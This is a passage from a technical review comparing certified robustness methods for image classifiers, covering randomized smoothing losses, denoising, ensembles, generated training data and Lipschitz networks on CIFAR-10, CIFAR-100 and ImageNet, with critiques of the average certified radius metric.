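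An image with all four copies classified correctly always gets the second term. An image with three correct copies gets it 32% of the time, and an image with two gets it 6% of the time. The loss therefore pushes images with nearly unanimous votes towards complete unanimity and puts little pressure on images with divided votes.

Sun and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The table gives each method's highest certified accuracy across the three levels.

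| Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, four copies | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| MACER | 78.7% | 68.3% | 55.9% | 42.1% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 47.5% | 33.7% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| Consistency | 75.8% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 46.0% | 35.9% | 22.9% | 16.6% |
| SmoothMix | 77.1% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 45.0% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 18.6% |
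| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 48.2% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |

SmoothAdv does worse here at radius 0.25 than in 2019 (65.6% against 73%), probably because the original grid included a lower noise level of 0.12.

At radii of 0.5 and above, replacing Gaussian training with any of these losses matters more than which loss you choose. At radius 0.5, they beat Gaussian training by 5.9 to 8.8 points. At radius 0.25, Gaussian training ranks fifth of the six methods, but the best is only 1.6 points ahead. Papers usually report CIFAR-100 results at radii from 0.14 to 0.42, so these losses may add very little at the smaller radii.

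### Removing the noise before classification

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier, so the smoothing theorem still applies. Nandy et al. credit Salman et al. (2020) and Carlini et al. (2022) with showing that this can give a standard classifier useful certificates.

The 2022 method uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Such a model trains on images of the form $\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $a$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as the noise grows. Smoothing produces $x+\sigma\varepsilon$ instead. Multiplying that by $\sqrt a$ gives the diffusion model's form if

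$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

For $\sigma=0.5$, this means $a=0.8$ if both use the same scale for colour values. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in one pass, and the classifier labels the estimate.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports results for denoising with a large pretrained classifier. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, its fixed-noise version has a certified accuracy about seven points higher than the Gaussian-trained network of Sun and colleagues at both radius 0.25 and radius 0.5. At $\sigma=1.0$, it is 4.3 points lower than Gaussian training at radius 0.5. These two results used different numbers of noisy copies (10,000 and 100,000), but this makes little difference at radii so far below the largest certifiable radius.

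Heavy noise probably destroys so much of the image that the denoiser has to make up details, and a classifier trained only on real images may be less accurate on the denoised images. Consistent with this, fine-tuning the classifier raised certified accuracy by two to five points in the paper's main method, which chooses the noise level for each image.

The advantage at low noise may come from the pretraining as much as from the denoising. Large pretrained classifiers have usually learned from many more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. When Salman and colleagues pretrained SmoothAdv's base classifiers on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25 but stayed at 38% at radius 1.0, so the gains there came only at small radii too. Comparing a denoised pretrained classifier with one trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of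 the denoiser.

Later papers have refined diffusion denoising, including *Consistency Purification* (2024). Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from 2020 to 2024, and this is one of only three that they credit with higher certified accuracy at every radius.

### Varying the noise within an ensemble

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, train five networks and smooth their combined prediction. They draw each training noise level at random from between half and one and a half times a base value, rather than giving all the networks the same noise, to make the networks less likely to share mistakes. Each network also learns from a teacher's softened class probabilities instead of the plain labels. Certification uses a single fixed noise level, so varying the training noise doesn't invalidate the certificate.

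They combined the networks using either an average weighted by each network's certified accuracy or a geometric median, which limits the influence of outliers. With the weighted average at $\sigma=0.25$, varying the noise lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79% to 76% at radius 0 but raised it from 31% to 36% at radius 0.75. At $\sigma=1.0$, varying the noise raised certified accuracy from 15% to 20% at radius 1.0 without lowering it at radius 0. With the geometric median, however, varying the noise at $\sigma=0.5$ lowered certified accuracy at nearly every radius, including from 25% to 17% at radius 1.0.

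On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ensemble raised certified accuracy more than the variable noise did. At $\sigma=0.125$ and radius 0.3, a single Gaussian-trained network certified 13% of images. The weighted ensemble certified 24% with the same noise for every network and 26% with variable noise.

CEAR looks better than it is because its baselines are weak. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, its best ensemble reaches 51% certified accuracy, compared with 37% for its single-network baseline. But the single Gaussian-trained network of Sun and colleagues reaches 50.0% at that radius and slightly outperforms the same ensemble at radii 0, 0.25 and 0.75. At radius 1.0, CEAR's best result is 25%, while CAT-RS reaches 38.5% with one network.

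A few of CEAR's numbers also look like misprints. One baseline's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rises from 7% to 9% between radii 0.4 and 0.5, which is impossible because every image certified at the larger radius is also certified at the smaller one.

### The case against average certified radius

Many of these papers rank methods by average certified radius, which is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting zero for every image that the smoothed classifier mislabels or abstains on. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, ten papers changed the model and claimed the best results. Seven of them based the claim on this average without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

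Sun and colleagues show that the average certified radius can favour a useless classifier. On a test set with two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer gets unanimous votes. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, its certified radius is $3.81\sigma$ on the half it labels correctly, so its average over the whole set is $1.9\sigma$. A classifier that gets 90% of the votes right on every image averages only about $1.3\sigma$.

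The ranking can also depend on the number of copies. In the same example, the constant classifier is ahead with 50 copies, behind with 100 and ahead again with 200.

With 100 balanced classes, the constant classifier would average only $0.04\sigma$, so this trick isn't a serious problem on CIFAR-100. A bigger problem is that the radius grows steeply as the vote nears unanimity. Raising the right class's share from 99% to 99.9% increases the certified radius from about $2.3\sigma$ to $3.0\sigma$. That adds as much to the average as raising the share on another image from 0% to 76%, because the radius stays at zero until the share passes one half.

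To see whether training had adapted to this, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each image influences the network's weight updates at the end of training. They compared easy images, where $p_A$ is above one half, with hard ones, where it is below. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$. A value above 1 in the last column means that easy images have more influence.

| Training | Average certified radius | Certified at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.5 | Pull of easy images relative to hard ones |
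|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 9.4% | 0.45 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 19.5% | 1.00 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 22.6% | 0.78 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 49.3% | 26.4% | 0.99 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 27.1% | 4.28 |

All four specialised methods beat Gaussian training on the average but certify fewer images at radius 0. Jeong and colleagues designed CAT-RS partly to protect accuracy on images with low confidence. It does better than SmoothMix at radius 0 but is still 6.4 points behind Gaussian training.

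Sun and colleagues then built a method that deliberately exploits the average certified radius. After some initial training, it discards the hard training images and shows the network the easiest ones more often. It also rotates each noise vector, without changing its length, towards a direction that fools the network. The method achieved the highest average certified radius in their CIFAR-10 comparison at all three noise levels, including 0.760 at $\sigma=0.5$.

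In their ablation at $\sigma=0.25$, discarding hard training images lowered certified accuracy at radius 0 by only 0.1 points and raised it at radius 0.5 by 3.7. Rotating the noise alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 by 4.6 points. At this noise level, the loss in accuracy seems to come from the adversarial noise rather than from discarding hard images. But at $\sigma=1.0$, where Gaussian training gets only about half of the test images right, discarding hard images lowered certified accuracy by 4.7 points.

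Comparing methods at one noise level also exaggerates the damage. Someone who cares about small radii can use less noise, so Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. By that measure, CAT-RS beats Gaussian training at every radius from 0.25 upwards. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii. Their evidence counts more against ranking methods by the average than against the methods themselves.

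The choice of measure matters most when many images have small margins. Suppose $\sigma=0.25$ and a CIFAR-100 image of a maple gets 45% of the votes. Raising its share to 75% would give it a certified radius of about 0.17, enough to certify it at 36/255. Raising an easy image from 99% to 99.9% would increase its radius from 0.57 to 0.75. The second change would raise the average certified radius slightly more, even though the easy image was already certified at all three of the usual radii, up to 108/255 (0.42).

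Sun and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their CIFAR-10 results under heavier noise give some indication of what happens when more images are hard. At radius 0, the certified accuracy of CAT-RS is below that of Gaussian training by 5.0 points at $\sigma = 0.25$, 6.4 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 8.3 at $\sigma = 1.0$. The gap also grows with the noise for MACER and SmoothMix, while SmoothAdv and consistency regularisation show no steady trend. If hard images on CIFAR-100 behave the same way, a method chosen for its average certified radius could certify fewer images at 36/255 than plain Gaussian training.

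Sun and colleagues suggest publishing the whole distribution of $p_A$ over the test set when comparing different numbers of noisy copies. On CIFAR-100, this would show how many images have a $p_A$ just below one half, where slightly better training or a tighter bound on the runner-up class could turn an abstention into a certificate.

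## Data augmentation and generated training images

CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, which limits what a network can learn whatever loss it trains with. Researchers enlarge such datasets by transforming the existing images or by drawing new ones from a generative model. Both methods change where training puts the decision boundary, but neither yields a certificate. Researchers still have to measure the trained network's margins with a verifier, a Lipschitz bound or a vote over noisy copies of each image.

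Random crops shift an image by a few pixels, flips mirror it, and AugMix blends several distorted versions of it, all without changing the label. Frequency-based mixing swaps part of an image's frequency content, such as its fine texture, with another image's. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers.

These transformations can't replace adversarial or noisy training, because a transformed image usually lies far outside the ball that a certificate covers. If neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.05, shifting a CIFAR image by one pixel moves it an $\ell_2$ distance of about $0.05\times55.4\approx2.8$, roughly twenty times the usual radius of 36/255. Transformed images help as extra photographs would, by showing the network more of what a class can look like.

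A diffusion model trained on the dataset can produce new images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* that such images help adversarial training. Using generative models trained only on the original training set, they closed much of the gap to networks trained with extra real photographs.

### Robust overfitting

More images help mainly because a network can become robust on its training images without becoming robust on new ones, which is called robust overfitting. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained two 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without augmentation, using a loss that rewarded a certified radius of 1. One, a plain fully connected network, reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, but did much worse on the test images at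 every radius. With augmentation and a more common loss, a convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 93% on the training images and 62% on the test images at radius 36/255.

This changed the view of what limits Lipschitz networks. Prach and Lampert had written in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) that fitting the training data generally seemed harder than generalising from it. Hu, Leino and colleagues also described the best Lipschitz networks as prone to underfitting in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023). Training time may partly explain the difference, since Prach and Lampert found that robust overfitting takes very many epochs. They also point out that a network with enough capacity for 50,000 images may not have enough for a much larger set.

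Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much overfitting harms certified networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute the falling certified accuracy of LipNeXt models with more than 256 million parameters to overfitting. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, found that certified accuracy at the last epoch was always within half a point of the best epoch, and concluded that robust overfitting wasn't an issue for their networks. These findings are compatible because certified accuracy on test images can hold steady during training and still be far below its level on training images. The LipNeXt models are also much larger.

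### How certified accuracy grows with real data

Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 to measure how much the amount of data matters. They used proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points. Training longer on the same images helped much less, and the benefit shrank as training went on.

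The rate of five points per doubling can hold only over part of the range of dataset sizes. Prach and Lampert describe an S-shaped curve across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which certified accuracy starts near chance, rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset size, and flattens as it approaches 100%. On CIFAR-100 the curve is almost flat for the smallest subsets, because the network learns very little that is robust from a few images per class.

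One possible reason for the logarithm is that the distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks slowly as the dataset grows. Prach and Lampert estimate that this distance shrinks like $n^{-1/28}$ for $n$ training images, so doubling the dataset brings the nearest one only about 2.4% closer. If the same rule holds within a class, having 500 images instead of 5,000 puts the nearest training image of the right class about 9% further away. That difference corresponds to more than three doublings of the data, so it could make robust overfitting considerably worse on CIFAR-100. Getting a typical nearest neighbour to within a distance of about 1 would take at least $10^{31}$ images, far too many for brute force to work.

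Prach and Lampert also prove that too little training data can limit robust accuracy even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. In their construction, each example has many large features, all either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches the label. A classifier that uses the tiny feature has 100% clean accuracy, but a minute perturbation erases that feature. A robust classifier has to learn the label of each combination separately. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over the possible rules, a robust classifier does no better than chance on the rest, and its overall robust accuracy stays below 51%.

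CIFAR-10 contains features that are useful for classification but too small to be robust. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. The last 2,560 components carry only 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on those alone still classified 85% of test images correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network reached a certified accuracy of just 9% on the training images. When they added back the 16 largest components, ordinary test accuracy was 86% and certified test accuracy was 35%. The largest components vary enough to be robust, but on their own they carry little information about the class of a new image.

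### What ordinary augmentation contributes

In the clearest measurement for deterministic certificates, which used images reduced to their 16 largest components, Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network certified 97% of the training images without augmentation and 64% with random crops, flips and erased patches. Augmentation evidently makes the training set much harder to memorise robustly. It is less clear how much it improves results on test images, because their main experiments all use the same transformations.

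The smoothed classifiers were trained with the same crops, flips and erased patches plus Gaussian noise, so their results don't isolate the effect of the transformations either. The closest evidence on image mixing for smoothed models comes from SmoothMix. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, it did better than Gaussian training at large radii and worse at radius 0. But SmoothMix also uses an adversarial search, and SmoothAdv, which doesn't mix images, shows the same pattern.

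Neither Prach and Lampert nor Altstidl and colleagues tested CutMix, AugMix or frequency-based mixing. Frequency-based mixing has the most obvious rationale of the three, because the low-variance components of natural images are mostly fine detail. Scrambling that detail should make a network rely less on the features that an attacker can erase with the smallest perturbations. But a Lipschitz network already has to ignore most fine detail, so the benefit for certified accuracy could be small.

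### Adding up to ten million generated images

Altstidl and colleagues ran the broadest test of generated images for deterministic certificates. They trained four existing architectures with 50,000 to 10 million additional images from a diffusion model, which was itself trained only on the original training set. Each epoch stayed the same length, with 30% real and 70% generated images.

Of the four architectures, $\ell_\infty$-dist Net and SortNet certify $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255. LOT, which uses orthogonal layers, and GloroNet, a version of LiResNet, certify $\ell_2$ perturbations of 36/255. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results are from the longest training runs, and the SortNet results are from the version without dropout.

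| Network | CIFAR-10, real images only | CIFAR-10, with generated | CIFAR-100, real images only | CIFAR-100, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$-dist Net | 57.19 / 34.00 | 62.02 / 37.53 | 25.99 / 9.36 | 27.73 / 10.47 |
| SortNet | 54.81 / 36.50 | 54.75 / 41.78 | 24.93 / 9.20 | 27.58 / 17.28 |
| LOT, large | 76.62 / 64.39 | 81.42 / 69.05 | 46.60 / 32.92 | 50.68 / 36.56 |
| GloroNet, large | 79.33 / 65.21 | 80.28 / 68.12 | 51.57 / 36.41 | 51.71 / 38.90 |

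Every network's certified accuracy rose by a larger proportion on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if overfitting is worse with fewer images per class. SortNet's gains look too large, though, because they are measured from a baseline without dropout, which SortNet needs to prevent overfitting when it has no generated images. With dropout, the baseline reaches 39.72% on CIFAR-10, and the gain is about two points instead of five. Altstidl and colleagues report only the dropout-free version on CIFAR-100, so the increase from 9.20% to 17.28% is probably too large as well.

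Using more than about one million generated images brought little or no further gain in certified accuracy. For the large LOT network on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 68.93% with one million generated images, 69.05% with five million and 69.03% with ten million. On CIFAR-100 it was 36.50%, 36.56% and 36.22%. The slight drop from five to ten million images on both datasets doesn't match Brau and colleagues' statement that certified accuracy improves monotonically with the number of generated samples.

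Generated images also seem to help far less than real ones. Going from 50,000 images to just over a million is 4.4 doublings, which would add 22 points if each added five, as a doubling of real data does. LOT gained less than five points in total, about as much as from one doubling of real data. The comparison is rough, because the curve for real data would have flattened well before adding 22 points.

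Longer training made more difference with generated images. Tripling the epochs left the large LOT network's certified accuracy almost unchanged with real images alone (64.53% against 64.39%) but raised it from 67.58% to 69.05% with generated ones. Altstidl and colleagues found that the networks with the biggest gap between training and test accuracy tended to gain most, and that training only on generated images worked better than training only on real ones. They didn't have the resources to repeat their runs, and they estimate that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

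In certified training with interval bounds, by contrast, generated images lowered certified accuracy. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, it fell from 35.08% without generated images to 21.07% with 200,000 and to zero with five million, while clean accuracy rose from 53.69% to 94.60%. The training schedule may have caused the drop, rather than the images. Doubling the number of epochs raised certified accuracy with 200,000 images to 33.05%, and a network reaches a clean accuracy of nearly 95% when robustness hardly counts in training. Altstidl and colleagues conclude instead that MTL-IBP can't benefit from generated data. Some of these figures are preliminary because the verifier ran out of time.

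Smoothed classifiers may benefit more from generated data than 1-Lipschitz networks do. When Prach and Lampert trained with up to a million generated images, the benefit for 1-Lipschitz networks eventually faded, while the estimated robust accuracy of a smoothed classifier kept rising. They estimated the class probabilities from 1,000 noisy copies of each image without accounting for sampling error, so the trend is informative but the figures aren't certified accuracies.

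### The gain on CIFAR-100

LipNeXt provides a later and larger test. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report results for the same 256-million-parameter design on CIFAR-100 without and with generated images:

| | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| With generated images | 62.1% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| Gain in points | 4.7 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
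| Share of clean accuracy kept, before → after | – | 77% → 82% | 56% → 62% | 39% → 44% |

With generated images, enlarging LipNeXt also no longer hurt its performance. A 512-million-parameter version trained with them reached 63.6% clean accuracy and had higher certified accuracy at every radius, including 55.2% at 36/255 and 28.3% at 108/255.

Smaller networks gained at least as much from generated images. The certified accuracy of BRONet, which has 68 million parameters, rose from 40.2% to 49.1% at 36/255 and from 20.3% to 27.2% at 108/255. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt was 1.9 points ahead of BRONet at 108/255 without generated images and only 0.3 points ahead with them. Some of the apparent advantage of certain architectures on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from how well each network learns from too little data. On ImageNet, which has more than twice as many images per class, generated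 images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by only 3.1 points.

These gains depend partly on data from outside the CIFAR-100 training set. LipNeXt uses the images that Hu, Leino and colleagues generated with a diffusion model trained only on that set. But they then discarded the 20% of images that a separate classifier, pretrained on 940 million other images, classified with the least confidence. Altstidl and colleagues didn't filter their images, and their $\ell_2$ networks gained only 2.5 to 3.6 points on CIFAR-100. The filter could explain part of the difference, although the networks and training recipes also differ.

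### Better clean accuracy or wider margins

A network can certify more images because it labels more of them correctly or because its decision boundary lies further from the images it already got right. Both seem to matter for LipNeXt on CIFAR-100. If the ratio of certified to clean accuracy had stayed the same, the rise in clean accuracy would have added 3.6 of the 7.1 points gained in certified accuracy at 36/255, and 1.8 of the 5.3 points gained at 108/255. Wider margins would then account for about half of the gain at the smaller radius and two thirds at the larger one.

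Altstidl and colleagues compared certified radii with and without generated images. LOT's radii hardly changed on CIFAR-10, so they attribute its gain in certified accuracy to better clean accuracy. SortNet's clean accuracy fell slightly while its radii grew, so they attribute its gain to the larger radii.

Judging by their counts of individual test images, the two cases seem more alike. When trained with generated images, LOT certified and correctly labelled 698 test images for which it hadn't done both before, though it had already labelled 573 of them correctly. It no longer did both for 246 other images, but it still labelled 221 of those correctly. Images that both versions labelled correctly therefore account for 352 of the net gain of 452, or 78%. The same calculation for SortNet gives 77%.

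LOT's clean accuracy rose because 603 images became correct and only 182 became incorrect. But the network certified just 125 of those 603, so most ended up only slightly on the right side of the boundary. The most likely explanation is that the boundary moved a little in the right direction for many images at once, taking some from wrong to barely right and others from barely right to certified. LOT's typical radius could then stay the same even though many margins widened, because the newly correct images have small radii and pull the average down.

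### Adversarial training keeps improving for longer

Adversarial training keeps improving with more than a million generated images. Altstidl and colleagues cite results by Gowal and colleagues in which going from one million to 100 million images raised accuracy under attack by 2.65 percentage points for one network and 2.52 for another.

Altstidl and colleagues suggest that the gains may have stopped because of a theoretical property of Lipschitz networks described in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021). As the training set grows, a 1-Lipschitz network's loss on the training images converges to its loss on new ones. Once the two agree, more images of the same kind add little, and further improvement requires a larger network or a better method. In their own experiments, generated images had closed most of the gap between training and test accuracy by the time the gains stopped. An adversarially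 trained network has no such limit on its Lipschitz constant, so it can fit its training images in more ways and probably needs more of them before the gap closes.

Even so, adversarial training has diminishing returns. According to Brau and colleagues, the best empirical result on CIFAR-10 comes from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who used 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted trend levels off at about 90%, and reaching that would take around $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

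## The families compared as the radius and the number of classes grow

Lipschitz networks and smoothed classifiers both certify $\ell_2$ radii, so we can compare their results directly. On CIFAR-100, Lipschitz networks match or beat smoothing at small radii, but smoothing does better at large ones. On ImageNet, smoothing does better at every radius for which both families have published results, although the Lipschitz networks are far larger.

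### Published results at the closest radii

Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report results at radii of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 (36/255, 72/255 and 108/255), while papers on smoothing use multiples of 0.25. The table pairs the closest radii, so the smoothed classifiers have a slightly easier task in the "0.25–0.28" column and a harder one in the "0.42–0.50" column.

The LipNeXt rows come from Hu and colleagues, and the CAT-RS rows from Jeong and colleagues. The rows labelled "plain smoothing" show the sampling baseline from *RRISE*, a June 2026 paper on faster certification. All accuracies are percentages.

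| Dataset | Classifier and parameters | Extra data | Confidence, noisy copies per image | Test images | Clean | 0.14 | 0.25–0.28 | 0.42–0.50 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256M | none | deterministic | full set | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | unknown |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512M | generated images | deterministic | full set | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | unknown |
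| CIFAR-10 | CAT-RS, $\sigma=0.25$, 1.7M | none | 99.9%, 100,000 | 10,000 | 76.3 | unknown | 68.1 | 58.8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CAT-RS, $\sigma=0.5$, 1.7M | none | 99.9%, 100,000 | 10,000 | 62.3 | unknown | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain smoothing, $\sigma=0.25$, 11M | none | 75%, 10,000 | 10,000 | 70.9 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | AD-CERT, seven layers | none | deterministic | full set | 79.2 | not comparable ($\ell_\infty$) | not comparable | not comparable | not comparable |
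| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256M | none | deterministic | full set | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | unknown |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512M | generated images | deterministic | full set | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | unknown |
| CIFAR-100 | CAT-RS, $\sigma=0.25$, 1.7M | none | 99.9%, 100,000 | 10,000 | 48.2 | unknown | 39.8 | 31.7 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CAT-RS, $\sigma=0.5$, 1.7M | none | 99.9%, 100,000 | 10,000 | 35.8 | unknown | 30.5 | 25.7 | 17.5 |
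| CIFAR-100 | Plain smoothing, $\sigma=0.10$, about 4M | none | 75%, 10,000 | 10,000 | 34.8 | unknown | unknown | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SortNet | generated images | deterministic | full set | 27.6 | not comparable ($\ell_\infty$) | not comparable | not comparable | not comparable |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt trained for 0.14, 2B | none | deterministic | full set | 57.0 | 41.2 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
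| ImageNet | LipNeXt trained for 1.0, 2B | none | deterministic | full set | 41.0 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 22.4 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv (2019), best at each radius, 26M | none | 99.9%, 100,000 | 500 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 56 | 45 |
| ImageNet | CAT-RS, $\sigma=1.0$, 26M | none | 99.9%, 100,000 | 500 | 44 | unknown | unknown | 38 | 35 |

For the smoothed classifiers, "clean" means certified accuracy at radius 0, which counts abstentions as failures. The zeros occur because the number of noise samples is limited, so even a unanimous vote can't certify those radii at that noise level. "Full set" is a safe assumption for LipNeXt because each certificate takes only one pass through the network.

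The table has no rows for PGD, TRADES and MART because they have no published certificates on CIFAR-100 without smoothing, and because verifiers certify almost nothing for similar networks on easier data.

### Where the lead changes on CIFAR-100

Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so two classifiers can sometimes be compared using results at different radii. The smoothed CAT-RS classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ certifies 31.7% of CIFAR-100 images at radius 0.5, and therefore at least 31.7% at radius 0.42. LipNeXt certifies fewer at 0.42, with 22.2% without generated images and 28.3% with them.

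For the smaller radii, we can estimate the smoothed classifier's accuracy by drawing a straight line between its published points:

| | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CAT-RS (estimated) | 71.7% | 66.9% | 61.6% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 256M | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 512M, generated images | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, CAT-RS (estimated) | 43.5% | 38.8% | 34.2% |
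| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt, 256M | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt, 512M, generated images | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

Without generated images, LipNeXt and smoothing are about level at radius 0.14 on both datasets, and smoothing is ahead at 0.28 and 0.42. With generated images, LipNeXt is well ahead at 0.14 and roughly level with smoothing at 0.28. The pattern is much the same with 10 classes as with 100, so which method is ahead depends more on the radius than on the number of classes.

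Smoothing's relative lead grows slightly with the number of classes. At a radius of 0.42, the estimated accuracy of CAT-RS is 1.42 times that of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 and 1.54 times on CIFAR-100. The estimate at a radius of 0.14 may understate smoothing's accuracy, because a noise level of 0.25 is higher than that radius needs.

The choice of smoothed classifier matters as much as the choice of family. The plain smoothing baseline certifies 34.8% of CIFAR-100 images at radius 0, over 13 points less than CAT-RS, even though it uses less noise and allows a much higher failure probability. Part of the reason may be its network, EfficientNet-B0, which was designed for larger photographs. If this baseline were the only smoothed classifier compared, LipNeXt would look better at every radius, since it certifies 44.1% at 0.14.

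The training loss matters too. With $\sigma=0.25$ on CIFAR-100, Jeong and colleagues report these certified accuracies:

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 48.9% | 33.7% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 46.4% | 38.3% | 30.4% | 23.0% |
| MACER | 51.1% | 39.5% | 28.1% | 18.1% |
| Consistency | 39.3% | 33.1% | 26.9% | 21.0% |
| SmoothMix | 49.9% | 39.5% | 29.5% | 20.8% |
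| CAT-RS | 48.2% | 39.8% | 31.7% | 24.4% |

CAT-RS has 10.8 points higher certified accuracy than Gaussian training at radius 0.5 and only 0.7 points lower at radius 0. The Gaussian baseline was trained with one noisy copy per image, so a stronger baseline would probably reduce the gain at radius 0.5.

Consistency regularisation can reduce accuracy at small radii when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, it has a higher average certified radius than Gaussian training but certifies fewer images at radii 0 and 0.25. At $\sigma=0.5$, its accuracy at radius 0 is 24.3%, compared with 36.5% for Gaussian training. On CIFAR-10, the two are within 1.4 points of each other at that noise level. Jeong and colleagues used the same strength of regularisation on both datasets, so a weaker setting might avoid the loss on CIFAR-100.

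Abstentions also lower the certified accuracy of smoothed classifiers when there are many classes. *RRISE* reports that with plain smoothing on CIFAR-100, 19.7% of test images have a lower bound on $p_A$ between 0.5 and 0.75, but the smoothed classifier labels only 14.7% of those correctly. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures are 17.0% and 41.6%. Correct predictions with a narrow majority therefore make up about 3% of the CIFAR-100 test set. If the classifier is right no more often on images just below the abstention threshold of 0.5, tighter bounds on the runner-up class would turn few of this network's abstentions into correct certificates.

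### Clean accuracy and the share kept

Certified accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct predictions that are certified, so its fall from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 splits into two factors. For the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at radius 0.42, clean accuracy falls from 85.0% to 57.4% (a factor of 0.68), and the share certified falls from 51% to 39% (a factor of 0.76). Together, these reduce certified accuracy from 43.3% to 22.2% (a factor of 0.51).

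The table repeats the calculation for other models. Each row compares one method on both datasets. For smoothed models, the noise level is also the same on both.

| Model | Radius | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | Falls to | Clean accuracy falls to | Share kept falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 256M | 0.42 | 43.3% → 22.2% | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| LipNeXt, 256M, generated images | 0.42 | 54.9% → 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
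| BRONet | 0.42 | 42.5% → 20.3% | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| AOL | 0.42 | 49.0% → 20.7% | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| CAT-RS, $\sigma=0.25$ | 0.5 | 58.8% → 31.7% | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| SmoothAdv, $\sigma=0.25$ | 0.5 | 57.0% → 30.4% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.25$ | 0.5 | 42.2% → 20.9% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| CAT-RS, $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.5 | 50.5% → 25.7% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
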